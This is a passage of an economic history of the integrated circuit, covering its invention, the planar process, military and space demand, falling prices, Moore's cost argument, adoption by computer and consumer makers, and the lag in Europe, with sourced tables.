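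The Air Force wanted to do away with separate components. In its approach, which it called molecular electronics, a single block of material would do the work of a whole circuit, and no part of the block would correspond to a particular resistor or transistor. In April 1959 it gave Westinghouse a contract worth about $2 million to try this, although a Defense Department advisory group objected that the plan rested on abstract requirements instead of scientific evidence. In February 1960 Westinghouse demonstrated a phonograph with tiny blocks in place of the usual amplifier, and said that a conventional amplifier would have had perhaps ten times as many soldered connections. The demonstration helped keep the programme going, but the industry did not adopt the approach in its original form.

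### Kilby's circuit and Noyce's wiring

Jack Kilby joined Texas Instruments in May 1958, after running a production line for hearing-aid transistors at another company. Texas Instruments asked him to look for a simpler way to connect and assemble circuits. By the end of July he had realized that he could make resistors and capacitors from the same semiconductor as the transistors, and so put a whole circuit in one piece. Engineers normally made resistors from carbon or metal and capacitors from metal and an insulator, because those materials worked best. On 28 August he showed a working circuit made entirely of semiconductor parts, which were still separate. On 12 September he demonstrated one on a single bar of germanium. This was an integrated circuit, though he had made it by hand and connected some of its parts with fine wires that stood above the surface.

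One advantage of Kilby's idea was that engineers could keep using the circuit designs they knew, according to Charles Phipps, who helped plan the company's integrated-circuit business. In *Need for miniaturization and invention of the silicon integrated circuit*, a talk given fifty years later, Phipps (2008) explains that the chip still had recognisable transistors and resistors. Molecular electronics would have required engineers to start again.

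Kilby's circuit relied on wires attached by hand, so manufacturing it that way would have moved the joints onto the chip without eliminating them. Robert Noyce, at Fairchild in California, proposed forming all the wires at once as strips of aluminium on top of an insulating layer, using the same photographic method that shaped the transistors. He filed for a patent in July 1959, and a team under his colleague Jay Last built the first such circuit in 1960, as the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild's Approach* recounts. The two men's companies fought over the patents for years. The dispute ended in Noyce's favour, but most histories treat Kilby and Noyce as co-inventors.

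Kilby developed his integrated circuit without government money. The Air Force began to fund Texas Instruments only in 1959, after he had shown that the circuit worked, so the dates do not support its later claim that the integrated circuit was the first practical result of molecular electronics. Slomovic points out that Kilby's approach did not fit any of the military programmes then under way. Companies did learn from those programmes, however, that the armed services would pay well for a solution.

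### How the planar process works

Noyce's wiring depended on a method his colleague Jean Hoerni had devised to fix a fault in transistors. A transistor works at its junctions, the boundaries between regions of silicon that contain traces of different elements. A little phosphorus gives silicon extra electrons and makes it n-type, while a little boron leaves it short of electrons and makes it p-type. A common design has a thin p-type layer between two n-type regions.

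The leading transistors of the late 1950s had a raised, flat-topped shape called a mesa. Manufacturers made it by etching away the surrounding silicon, which left the edges of the junctions exposed. According to All About Circuits, welding the metal case shut threw off tiny particles that drifted inside and short-circuited the junctions. Such failures threatened the guidance computer of the first Minuteman missile. The Computer History Museum (2017) says this threat prompted Hoerni's work, though he had written down the main idea in December 1957.

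Silicon forms a hard, glassy oxide when heated in oxygen. Manufacturers already used this oxide as a stencil, then removed it because they thought it was contaminated. Hoerni left it on. In outline, the planar process goes as follows:

1. Workers saw a rod of pure n-type silicon into thin wafers, polish them, and heat them in oxygen until an insulating oxide covers the surface.
2. They coat the oxide with a light-sensitive film and shine light through a glass mask that carries the same pattern many times over. Developing the film uncovers small areas of oxide.
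3. Acid eats through the uncovered oxide and opens windows to the silicon. Workers then strip off the film.
4. In a furnace, boron vapour enters the silicon through the windows and turns a shallow patch beneath each one p-type. The boron also spreads slightly sideways, so the edge of the junction meets the surface underneath the oxide, where dirt and metal cannot reach it.
5. A fresh layer of oxide covers the patch. Workers repeat the masking with a smaller window inside it and let in phosphorus, which makes an n-type region within the p-type one. Each patch is now a transistor.
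6. They open contact holes in the oxide, coat the whole wafer with aluminium, and etch away what they do not want.
7. They test the devices on the wafer, cut it up, and package the ones that work.

For a transistor, the aluminium in step 6 only needs to form the contacts. Noyce extended it across the oxide to connect one device to the next. A narrow strip of p-type silicon could serve as a resistor, and a junction could serve as a capacitor. Further junctions kept current from leaking between neighbouring devices. An integrated circuit therefore needed different masks from a planar transistor, but much the same furnaces, chemicals and skills.

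Hoerni had a working planar transistor in March 1959. Phipps remembers Fairchild announcing planar transistors for immediate sale that same month and drawing attention away from Kilby's circuit. The Computer History Museum's *1959* entry dates the first commercial sale to April 1960, so Phipps may be combining trade shows from two different years. Either way, planar transistors were earning money before anyone had a use for planar circuits. Fairchild also licensed the planar process across the industry.

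### Why informed people doubted the chip

At technical meetings in 1959 and 1960, speakers for each rival approach argued its merits, and the integrated circuit came under regular attack. Yield, the share of manufactured circuits that work, was one of the main targets. If a circuit has ten parts and 90% of each kind come out well, the share of good circuits should be

0.9 × 0.9 × … (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

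If each part on a chip has a 90% chance of being good, and defects are independent, a chip with twenty parts has only a 12% chance of working. A company that made the parts separately could throw away the bad ones and build every circuit from good ones, but a single bad part on a chip ruins the whole circuit. For 90% of ten-part chips to work, each part would need a yield of about 99%, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The same multiplication of probabilities that made hand-joined equipment unreliable seemed to make chips unaffordable.

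The calculation assumes that parts fail independently, as they roughly do when they come from different production lines. In planar production, all the parts on a chip go through the same furnace at the same time, so some faults ruin them all together. If one wafer in ten is overheated and ruined, and everything on the other nine works, the yield is 90% for a single part and also for a circuit of ten or a hundred parts. Other faults, such as those caused by a speck of dust on the mask, occur at random spots. Their number depends mostly on the area of the chip, and the parts were shrinking. By 1964, a chip with twelve transistors could be smaller than the piece of silicon in Fairchild's first planar transistor.

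Neither point guaranteed high yields, and manufacturers often did not get them. Slomovic reprints typical figures from the mid-1970s, in which about 26% of chips of a well-established type survived every stage of production and only 9% of a new type did. The doubters' figure of 35% was, if anything, too high, but they were wrong about the cost. Most bad chips failed an electrical test while still on the wafer, before manufacturers had paid to package them. If a wafer costs $50 to process and holds 200 chips, a 35% yield gives 70 good chips at about 71 cents each, and a 90% yield would lower that only to 28 cents. Ten separate parts would each need a package, a test and several joints. Adding parts to a chip raised its cost much less than proportionally, as long as the yield did not collapse.

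Other objections held up better. Almost all the circuits that companies assembled in 1959 were analog, meaning they handled smoothly varying signals such as sound. These often needed precise resistors, or coils of wire, that nobody could make in silicon. Digital circuits only have to distinguish one voltage level from another, so they could tolerate less precise parts, but Phipps says they did not become the majority of American circuits until 1968. Critics also worried about heat, handling and unknown reliability, and the chip's supporters had little data to answer them.

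Buyers were also doubtful. Texas Instruments put a trial circuit on sale in March 1960 and sold between two and six a month. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, chose not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers.

### Apollo and Minuteman II

An Air Force laboratory in Ohio kept the work at Texas Instruments going. Dick Alberts, a department head at the laboratory, found money for it despite opposition from his headquarters. The Air Force then paid for a pilot production line and a small computer made from integrated circuits. In the autumn of 1961, Texas Instruments showed this computer beside an equivalent one made from separate parts. The company launched a catalogue of six compatible circuits at about the same time. Fairchild brought out its first circuits in 1961 without government support.

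Two decisions in 1962 turned these samples into a business. NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon programme would use integrated circuits. Shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a new version of its intercontinental missile. The designers had to extend the missile's range without reducing its payload or reliability. New engines would have required an expensive development programme, so they cut the weight of the electronics. Autonetics, the contractor for the guidance system, considered thin films and Micro-Modules before it settled on integrated circuits.

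In April 1962 Autonetics asked for bids on thirteen types of circuit, with prices for five years of production. Texas Instruments offered all thirteen as an all-or-nothing package, using learning curves to estimate how far its costs would fall. It won the contract in the autumn. Phipps describes the next two years as full of "disappointments and frustrations". The contract took up all the company's circuit designers, and the circuits needed several different manufacturing processes, which the plant could not keep under control. For much of 1963, nobody could predict how many good circuits of any type the plant would produce. Defence orders had priority, so other customers waited. The integrated-circuit department lost money heavily and went through five heads in its first five years, while the transistor departments made good profits.

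Customers' own schedules caused part of the delay. Manufacturers usually put a new transistor into production equipment within four to six months. An integrated circuit needed three to five times as many designers, and several years could pass between an engineer's decision to use it and the first large order. Many military projects adopted the company's catalogue circuits in 1962 but bought almost none that year, and some never reached production.

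The circuits were reliable, which was the main promise made for them. Air Force Systems Command reported from tests for the Apollo computer that each circuit had an expected life of about 20 million hours, or more than 2,000 years. A computer with 4,000 such circuits would still break down about every 5,000 hours, or seven months, but that is much longer than a trip to the moon. The first Minuteman II guidance computer flew successfully in a test in late 1964.

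Tilton compiled figures for the government's share of the early market, and Slomovic reprints them. The column for other buyers is Tilton's totals minus his government figures.

| Year | Total shipments, $ millions | Government, $ millions | Other buyers, $ millions | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
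| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates. For 1965, Mowery's table gives the same $79 million total but a government share of 55%, or about $43 million. That table divides the market by use and lists computers separately at 35%, so it may count some computers bought by the government under that heading. On either figure, public agencies bought most of the integrated circuits sold in the United States until at least 1965, seven years after the invention. Government spending then doubled between 1965 and 1968, but its share of the market fell because private purchases grew faster.

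The first consumer product to use an integrated circuit was a hearing aid, as it had been for the transistor. Zenith put the circuit into a small model worn behind the ear, and its amplifier came from work for a NASA satellite. The integrated circuit reached hearing aids about six years after its invention, compared with five years for the transistor.

### Orders and research money

The American government helped the semiconductor industry by buying its products and funding its research, and most historians think the purchases helped more. Langlois and Steinmueller put direct federal funding for semiconductor research and production methods at $66 million between 1955 and 1961. By Slomovic's figures, federal agencies bought $842 million worth of semiconductors over the same seven years, nearly thirteen times as much. The armed services also funded research indirectly through their weapons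 contractors, but in 1959 direct and indirect funding together came to at most $24 million, compared with $180 million in purchases.

The record of who invented what is better evidence than the two sums, because purchases pay for equipment as well as progress. The government spent about $5 million on research into silicon transistors, but Texas Instruments developed the first commercial one with its own money. Fairchild also used private money to develop the planar process, which made most of the production lines that the armed services had helped to build obsolete. Both companies had military customers in mind. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize, because a company could win it only by making something that met the specification, whatever method it used.

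Government research funding and military orders also went largely to different firms. In 1959, AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight tube makers received 78% of the government's research funds for semiconductors, although they made only 37% of sales. Newer firms made 69% of the sales to the armed services. Officials who awarded research contracts favoured companies with established laboratories, while purchasing officials bought from any firm that could deliver the parts.

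Military buyers also paid about twice as much per device as private buyers in the later 1950s, according to Slomovic, while Langlois and Steinmueller give a ratio of four to one for transistors alone. Some of the difference reflects stricter requirements. The high prices let companies earn a return on small quantities while their costs were still falling, when few private customers would have bought the devices.

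Research funding still deserves some of the credit, because without the Air Force's pilot line and demonstration computer, Texas Instruments would have had less to offer Autonetics in 1962. Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* treats the funding of research, factories and purchases as parts of one military effort to create new kinds of electronics, and at Texas Instruments they are hard to separate. Fairchild is a better test of their separate effects, because it reached the market in the same year as Texas Instruments without public funds, though it too depended on demand from missiles and spacecraft.

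Phipps judges that the large Minuteman contract harmed his company's position in the wider market for several years because it left little capacity for other customers. The figures also cannot show how long private buyers would have taken to start buying on their own. Langlois and Steinmueller suggest that without military demand, American firms would have developed at about the same pace as firms in Europe and Japan, which concentrated on germanium transistors for consumer products. European firms stayed competitive in germanium until at least 1964, so their slower move to silicon looks more like a response to different customers than a lack of skill.

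The armed services also sped up the spread of knowledge between companies. They did not want a missile to depend on one factory, so they required a second source, another American company that could make an identical part. The first company had to share its designs and enough of its manufacturing methods for the second to match the part, which a competitor would normally have needed years to work out. New companies often welcomed the rule because they could reassure customers by letting a larger firm make their circuit too, or, if they had no product of their own, earn money as a second source for another company's. In Western Europe, defence ministries gave most of their contracts to established suppliers, and more of their research money went to government and university laboratories that did not sell products.

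## How the integrated circuit replaced separate components, 1964 to 1979

Integrated circuits grew from 6% of American semiconductor sales by value in 1964 to half in 1972. Missile and space orders had lowered prices enough for other buyers to consider chips, and those buyers switched one product at a time. Makers of small computers were among the first to switch, and IBM followed around 1970. Television makers were still using vacuum tubes in the early 1970s.

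### What a chip saved

By late 1965 a chip could cost less than the parts it replaced. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) describes a Fairchild circuit that manufacturers could buy for 99 cents. It contained four transistors and six resistors, which formed two logic gates (circuits that combine on-off signals). The same parts cost about $1.50 if bought separately, and wiring and packaging them brought the total to around $6.

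In return, equipment makers lost some freedom to change their designs. With separate parts, an engineer could improve a product by swapping one resistor for another. Changing a chip required new masks and new etching, and turning an existing circuit into a chip could cost $10,000 or more. A firm that saved $5 on each circuit had to build 2,000 of them to recover $10,000.

Chip makers got round this problem by selling standard logic families, which were sets of chips designed so that the output of one could drive the inputs of the next without extra parts. The manufacturer paid for the masks once and sold the same gates to everybody. Two main types were diode-transistor logic (DTL), in which diodes combine the incoming signals and a transistor amplifies the result, and transistor-transistor logic (TTL), which used transistors for both jobs and ran faster. *Transnational Activity and Market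 Entry in the Semiconductor Industry* (Lake, 1976) dates the first commercial production of DTL to 1962 and of TTL to 1964.

Transistor-transistor logic (TTL) soon displaced diode-transistor logic (DTL). Dataquest's *Market Estimate Worksheets* (1975), a set of market-research tables revised in July 1976, put North American shipments in 1969 at $142 million for TTL and $114 million for DTL. By 1974, TTL shipments had risen to $469 million and DTL shipments had fallen to $49 million. TTL's share of the combined total rose from 55% to 91% in those five years, while integrated circuits as a whole were still replacing separate components.

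Average prices show how quickly commercial buyers became able to afford chips. The prices for 1962–68 come from Tilton, and dividing his sales figures by these prices gives the number of chips sold. Later figures come from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Transistors and Diodes* (1975), an inquiry into job losses at General Electric's semiconductor plants.

| Year | Average price of a chip | Chips shipped, millions |
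|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 0.1 |
| 1963 | $31.60 | 0.5 |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 2.2 |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 9.5 |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 29 |
| 1967 | $3.32 | 69 |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 134 |
| 1969 | $1.65 | 278 |
| 1970 | $1.59 | 292 |
| 1971 | $1.44 | 406 |
| 1972 | $1.16 | 604 |
| 1973 | $1.16 | 734 |

Prices varied widely around the average. In 1965 an industrial buyer could already get a simple circuit for a dollar, but expensive military versions pulled the average up to $8.33. Between 1964 and 1968 the average price fell by about 27% with each doubling of cumulative output, close to the rate for silicon transistors a few years earlier. From 1969 to 1973 it fell by only about 14% per doubling. By then manufacturers were using much of their progress to put more components on each chip instead of selling the same chip for less.

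### Moore's cost curve

Gordon Moore, who ran Fairchild's research, explained the economics of that choice in April 1965 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, an article for the trade magazine Electronics. People remember it for its forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. The forecast rested on an argument about cost:

cost per working component = cost of making one chip / (components per chip × yield)

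Adding components to a small chip spreads the cost of the silicon, the package and the testing over more of them. But each added component also lowers the share of chips that work. Beyond some point this loss outweighs the saving, so the cost per component first falls and then rises as the number of components per chip grows.

Suppose every chip costs $1 to make, whether or not it works, and the yield of a chip with n components is e^(−n/50). A chip with 50 components then has a yield of 37%. If better production or smaller components halve the number of fatal defects, the yield becomes e^(−n/100).

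| Components per chip | Cost per working component, original process | Cost per working component, improved process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 cents | 11.1 cents |
| 25 | 6.6 cents | 5.1 cents |
| 50 | 5.4 cents | 3.3 cents |
| 100 | 7.4 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 200 | 27.3 cents | 3.7 cents |

With the original process, the cost per component is lowest on chips with 50 components. The improved process halves the cost per component on chips with 100, making that the cheapest size. It barely changes the cost on chips with ten, because nearly all of those chips already worked. A manufacturer therefore gained little from better production unless it also designed chips with more components.

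Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The number had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he extended the trend to 65,000 components in 1975. Growth turned out somewhat slower. Langlois and Steinmueller report that transistors per chip rose from 10 to 4,000 in the industry's first decade, doubling every 14 months, and to more than 500,000 in its second, doubling every 17 months.

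The argument held only if buyers wanted the larger chips in quantity. A chip with two gates could go into almost any digital machine, but one with a thousand components might suit only one model from one manufacturer. The industry therefore needed products that used large circuits and sold in large numbers.

### IBM's modules and its rivals' chips

In April 1964, IBM announced System/360, a family of compatible computers of different sizes. They used hybrid circuits that the company called Solid Logic Technology. Each module was a ceramic square half an inch across, with wiring and resistors printed on it. Machines soldered tiny unpackaged transistors and diodes to the surface. The modules were much smaller than ordinary transistor circuits, but their transistors were still separate pieces of silicon.

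IBM chose hybrids largely because its engineers had to decide in 1961, when the first chips were just reaching the market. IBM took more than a thousand orders in the month after it announced the System/360, and a large computer needed thousands of modules. The whole American industry shipped about 2.2 million chips in 1964, most of them for the government. A System/360 built with chips would have depended on suppliers who could not yet predict their own output.

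IBM also wanted control over its components. In the late 1950s it had relied on Texas Instruments, and in 1959 it shipped that company an automated transistor production line that IBM had designed. By 1960 IBM had set up its own components division. According to Langlois and Steinmueller, IBM wanted to be able to change a computer's circuits and overall design at the same time, because the computer's speed depended on how well the two fitted together. They add that IBM wanted to control quality itself because a breakdown in a central computer could stop a customer's whole operation.

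Some of IBM's competitors used integrated circuits sooner. Scientific Data Systems delivered a small computer that used them, the SDS 92, in 1965. RCA used them in larger models of its Spectra 70, a direct rival to System/360, and was buying about half a million dollars' worth from outside suppliers, according to Electronics World. System/360 was still very successful, and RCA gave up making computers in 1971. Customers cared about software, service and compatibility at least as much as about the components.

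According to Electronics World, hybrids suited special items and short production runs, while chips would be cheaper for mass production. IBM used hybrids for one of the largest production runs in electronics because it had to commit several years before chips were cheap, and it kept them for the life of the design. Its next main family, System/370, used chips for its logic when it appeared in 1970, nine years after IBM chose hybrids. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, therefore switched to chips about five years after the first commercial computers that used them. By the 1970s it was making more integrated circuits than any other company.

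### Calculators and computer memory

Desk calculators met Moore's condition, since they needed a fairly large circuit and sold in large numbers. Sharp's first electronic calculator, in 1964, contained 530 transistors and 2,300 diodes. It weighed 25 kg and cost ¥535,000, or about $1,490 at the exchange rate of the time. In 1969 Sharp released a model built around four large chips for ¥99,800, or about $277. The chips came from Autonetics, the contractor that had put integrated circuits into Minuteman II. By 1971 manufacturers could fit a calculator's main circuits on one chip, and an order for calculator chips had led Intel to develop the microprocessor.

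These large chips used metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, which were slower than those in TTL chips but took up less space and needed fewer production steps. Space mattered more than speed in a machine that waited for a person to press the keys. Dataquest puts North American shipments of MOS chips at $21 million in 1969 and $592 million in 1974, a rise from 4% to 40% of all chip shipments.

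Computer memory suited large chips even better, because it consists of one small circuit repeated thousands of times and every computer needs it. Most computers of the 1960s stored data in magnetic cores, small rings of ferrite threaded on a grid of wires, one for each bit. Intel's 1103, which went on sale in October 1970, held 1,024 bits on one MOS chip and was cheap enough to compete with cores. That year IBM announced a System/370 model whose main memory consisted entirely of chips.

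The 1103, the new type with a 9% yield in Slomovic's figures, was hard to make. Four-fifths of the chips on a finished wafer failed their first electrical test. According to Langlois and Steinmueller, who misprint its number as 1003, it still became the world's best-selling integrated circuit in 1972 and brought in more than 90% of Intel's revenue of $23.4 million. That revenue equaled about 3% of North American chip shipments, so even the leading memory chip was a small part of the market at first.

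Memory also gives a cleaner measure of falling cost than the average price of a chip, because a bit is the same product from one year to the next. Slomovic reproduces a learning curve for MOS memory chips from 1973 to 1978 in which the price per bit fell 32% each time the industry doubled the total number of bits it had made. From 1969 to 1973, the average price of a chip fell less than half as much per doubling.

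### Radios and televisions

Manufacturers of radios and television sets had less reason to adopt integrated circuits quickly. A loudspeaker or picture tube largely determined the size of the product, so smaller circuits would have done little to shrink it. Most of the circuits were also analog, which made them harder to produce as chips. Electronics World reported that less than 2% of chip sales in 1964 were for consumer products, of which hearing aids were the main one.

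Television makers usually adopted transistors before chips, though the magazine had expected some to go straight from vacuum tubes to chips. Motorola's Quasar colour set of 1967, for example, used transistors almost throughout. Tubes disappeared slowly. American consumption of receiving tubes fell from 269 million in 1969 to 159 million in 1973, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. Owners of older sets needed replacements, and tubes could still handle high voltages and currents that semiconductors could not. In 1973, 26 years after the invention of the transistor, American factories still shipped $152 million worth of tubes.

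American semiconductor figures also leave out much of the change in consumer electronics, because many products came from abroad with their components already inside. In 1973 imports supplied 80% of the radios and 39% of the television sets that Americans bought. A chip that a Japanese factory put into a radio for the American market isn't counted in American chip sales or imports.

### Who bought the chips

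Langlois and Steinmueller reprint a breakdown of American chip sales by type of user. The consumer figure for 1965 is the remainder after subtracting the other categories, and some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Buyer | 1962 | 1965 | 1969 | 1974 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100% | 55% | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| Computers | 0% | 35% | 44% | 36% | 38% |
| Industry | 0% | 9% | 16% | 30% | 38% |
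| Consumer products | 0% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| Total domestic sales, $ millions | 4 | 79 | 413 | 1,204 | 2,080 |

Computers were the largest market for most of the period after the government's share fell. Industrial uses, such as factory controls, test instruments and telephone equipment, grew from about $66 million in 1969 to about $790 million in 1978 and drew level with computers. Consumer products grew from about $17 million in 1969 to $181 million in 1974, as calculators and digital watches went on sale. Government purchases rose from about $149 million in 1969 to roughly $208 million in 1978, but the rest of the market grew much faster.

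Some people in the industry foresaw the scale of this growth. In 1965 Electronics World projected sales of half a billion dollars in 1970, more than twelve times the 1964 level. The Commission's figure for 1970 is $465 million and Dataquest's is $524 million. The magazine's price forecast was less accurate: it projected an average of $1 for 1970, and the actual average was $1.59.

### Chips' share of semiconductor sales

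Chips' share of American semiconductor shipments, calculated from Slomovic's figures, rose from 0.7% in 1962 to 6.1% in 1964, 13.2% in 1966 and 26.9% in 1968. These shares can be used to test how well a logistic curve would have predicted the rest of the transition.

The curve's steepness, b, depends on the ratio of chips to other semiconductors. In 1964 the ratio was 41/635, or 0.0646, and in 1968 it was 312/847, or 0.3684. So

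b = (ln 0.3684 − ln 0.0646) / 4 = 0.435

The ratio was growing by about 55% a year. At that rate chips would reach half of sales early in 1970, and their takeover time would be 4.39 / 0.435, or about ten years. The curve gives a share of 83% for 1974.

The two figures for 1974 that make the forecast look completely wrong do not cover the same sales. Langlois and Steinmueller's table gives chip sales of $1,204 million, only 31% of the $3,916 million that Slomovic gives for all semiconductors, but the chip figure includes only domestic sales. The semiconductor total comes from a Census survey whose figures rise by 81% between 1972 and 1973, while Dataquest's rise by 47% and the Commission's by 20%. The survey seems more likely to have changed what it counted than to have recorded a boom that the other two sources missed.

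The share is much higher when both figures have the same coverage. Langlois and Steinmueller also cite a Commerce Department figure of about $2.1 billion for all American chip shipments in 1974, which is 54% of Slomovic's total. Dataquest first estimated that North American customers bought $2,199 million of semiconductors that year, including $1,191 million of chips, which is also 54%. Its revised figures for shipments by North American producers give 57%.

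Dataquest's shipment figures provide a consistent series from 1969 to 1975 for testing the forecast. In the table, the measured shares up to 1968 come from Slomovic and the later ones from Dataquest.

| Year | Measured share | Curve fitted to 1964–68, rising to 100% | Curve rising to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 1965 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1966 | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| 1967 | 21% | 19% | 20% |
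| 1968 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 1969 | 38% | 36% | 34% |
| 1970 | 43% | 47% | 41% |
| 1971 | 46% | 58% | 47% |
| 1972 | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| 1973 | 55% | 76% | 55% |
| 1974 | 57% | 83% | 57% |
| 1975 | 57% | 89% | 58% |

The forecast was good for one year and fair for two, but by 1974 it was 26 percentage points too high. The Commission's series for 1969 to 1973 also shows the slowdown. It starts at the same 37.5%, reaches 49% in 1971 and then stays at about 50%. Dataquest counted hybrid circuits as integrated circuits until 1972 and then left them out. Excluding them throughout lowers the 1969 share to 34% and delays the halfway point by a few months, but does not change the pattern.

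A curve with a ceiling of 60%, a steepness of 0.5 and a midpoint in mid-1968 fits all twelve years closely. Its takeover time is about nine years, from 6% of the market in 1964 to 54% in 1973. But nobody could have told in 1968 which ceiling was right, because both curves fit the first five years about equally well, differing by less than one percentage point in each year. In 1974 they differ by 26 points.

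The 60% ceiling was temporary. Chips now account for more than four-fifths of world semiconductor sales, and a forecaster who took 60% for the final limit in 1975 would have underestimated their eventual share.

### Why the rise slowed

Chips replaced separate components that handled weak signals, but motor controls and power supplies still needed separate transistors and diodes that could carry large currents without overheating. North American shipments of power transistors rose from $130 million in 1969 to $225 million in 1974. Shipments of light-emitting diodes and other optical devices, which served new purposes such as calculator displays, rose from $37 million to $136 million. Some of this growth came from the spread of chips, since equipment full of logic circuits still needed a power supply and a display.

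If the market includes only chips and the components they could readily replace, chips passed half of sales in about 1968, four years earlier than in the market as a whole. Those components were small-signal transistors and diodes, which Dataquest lists separately from those made for power. Chips had 57% of sales in this narrower market in 1969 and 82% in 1974. The 82% is close to the original forecast of 83% only by coincidence, because that forecast was for a larger market.

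The usual sales figures omit components that companies made for their own use, and Slomovic warns that this omission matters a great deal for chips. In 1978, American firms that sold chips on the open market made 48% of the world's output by value, while IBM, AT&T and others that produced chips for their own use made another 20%. If these in-house producers made few separate components and the proportions were similar in 1975, including their output would raise chips' share in that year from 57% to about 65%. In the 1960s, when IBM was filling its modules with separate transistors, including in-house output would have lowered chips' share. The transition as a whole therefore started more slowly and went further than the sales figures suggest.

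### Value, units and components

Chips' share of sales by value is one of three reasonable measures of the shift, and the other two give very different dates. By number of devices sold, chips made up 8% of American semiconductor shipments in 1969 and 17% in 1973, according to the Commission. I-Connect007's *Semiconductor Shipments Dominated by Opto-Sensor-Discrete Devices* puts their worldwide share at only 22% in 1980. Other devices were still the majority in 2016, when separate components such as transistors and diodes alone made up 44% of units.

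Counting units understates the change because one chip does the work of many separate parts. When a buyer replaces twenty transistors with one chip, transistor sales fall by twenty units and chip sales rise by one. Chips had a larger share by value than by units because each one cost more. In 1973 the average chip sold for $1.16, the average transistor for 32 cents and the average diode for 17 cents.

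Counting all transistors, both separate and inside chips, gives the earliest date for the change. American firms shipped 1,192 million separate transistors and 278 million chips in 1969, so most of the transistors sold that year were inside chips if the average chip contained more than 4.3. Even the simple 99-cent circuit of 1965 had four, and a common TTL chip with four gates had sixteen. In 1965, the average chip would have needed about 64 transistors for chips to hold the majority, which was more than most chips of the time could hold. Transistors in chips must therefore have overtaken separate ones between 1965 and 1969.

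Shares by value also depend on price, so a falling price can hide continuing adoption. Suppose manufacturers build 100 million circuits a year, each with either four 30-cent transistors or one 99-cent chip. When half the circuits use chips, chips take 45% of spending on semiconductors. If the chip's price drops to 25 cents while transistors stay at 30, chips take only 17%, even though half the circuits still use them. To keep its share of spending, the cheaper product has to be used in more equipment or perform more functions in each piece. Some of the slowdown after 1970 may therefore reflect falling prices rather than a loss of interest among engineers, although the sales figures alone cannot show how much.

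### Why Europe moved later

European producers were several years behind American ones. Integrated circuits made up 13% of European semiconductor shipments in 1969, a level American firms had reached in 1966, and 37.5% in 1974, the American figure for 1969. By this measure, the lag grew from three years to five. Japanese producers were in a similar position, with 17% in 1969 and 33% in 1974.

Langlois and Steinmueller attribute most of Europe's delay, as with the earlier move to silicon transistors, to much lower demand from computer makers and the armed services, the main buyers of digital circuits. Europe's large electronics companies, such as Philips and Siemens, expected little demand for chips and began making them only in the late 1960s. Even then, they usually started with analog circuits, which their own other divisions could use.

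If customers were the main cause, European buyers should have been slow to use chips even when they could get them from American suppliers, and they were. American firms supplied between 50% and 70% of the European market, through imports or from factories in Europe, yet chips made up only 39% of what European customers spent on semiconductors in 1974, compared with 54% in North America. A shortage of technical skill in European companies would explain why they sold few chips, but not why their customers bought few from anyone.

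Government policy may have made the problem worse. By the mid-1960s, Britain, France and Germany had begun programmes to build up national computer industries, partly to create demand for locally made chips. They gave most of their support to a few established firms, and Britain and France encouraged mergers to create "national champions". The mergers reduced competition at home without producing companies that could match the Americans. National telephone authorities also bought from domestic suppliers, which divided the European market into pieces too small for long production runs. IBM avoided a 17% tariff by manufacturing in Europe, and no European computer maker grew to a similar scale.

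### How long did it take?

Replacing separate components with integrated circuits took anywhere from about ten years to more than fifty, counting from Kilby's first circuit in 1958.

| Measure of the change | When it happened | Years from 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Private buyers take more than half of American chip sales | 1967 | 9 |
| Chips pass half of sales in the market for low-power components | about 1968 | 10 |
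| More transistors sold inside chips than separately | between 1965 and 1969 | 7–11 |
| IBM's main computer family uses chips | 1970 | 12 |
| Chips reach half of all American semiconductor sales by value | about 1972 | 14 |
| Chips reach half of all semiconductor devices sold worldwide | not by 2016 | more than 58 |

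## From cheap chips to measured productivity, 1971 to 2005

Chips reached half of American semiconductor sales in about 1972, but American productivity growth did not speed up until about 1995. For most of that time, the semiconductor industry was too small to affect national figures directly. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) puts the industry's value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) at 0.13% of American national output in 1975, 0.26% in 1985 and 0.70% in 1995. If the industry's productivity had risen by 40% a year throughout, it would have added 0.05 percentage points to national growth in 1975 and 0.28 points in 1995 (its share of output times its productivity growth). Any larger gain had to come from the firms that used chips, mostly inside computers.

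### The microprocessor and the office computer

In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel for about a dozen custom chips for a new range of machines. Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, suggested replacing most of them with one general-purpose chip that would follow instructions held in a separate memory chip. Federico Faggin led the detailed design, and Intel put the result, the 4004, on general sale in November 1971. It had about 2,300 transistors and was the first microprocessor sold commercially.

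An ordinary logic chip performs one fixed function. A microprocessor fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out (such as adding or comparing two numbers) and goes on to the next. An engineer who wants it to run a cash register instead of a calculator can write a new program without needing new masks. This solved the problem of selling large chips in large numbers, which Moore's cost argument had left open. Makers of petrol pumps, traffic lights and laboratory instruments could all buy the same microprocessor, even if none of them needed many.

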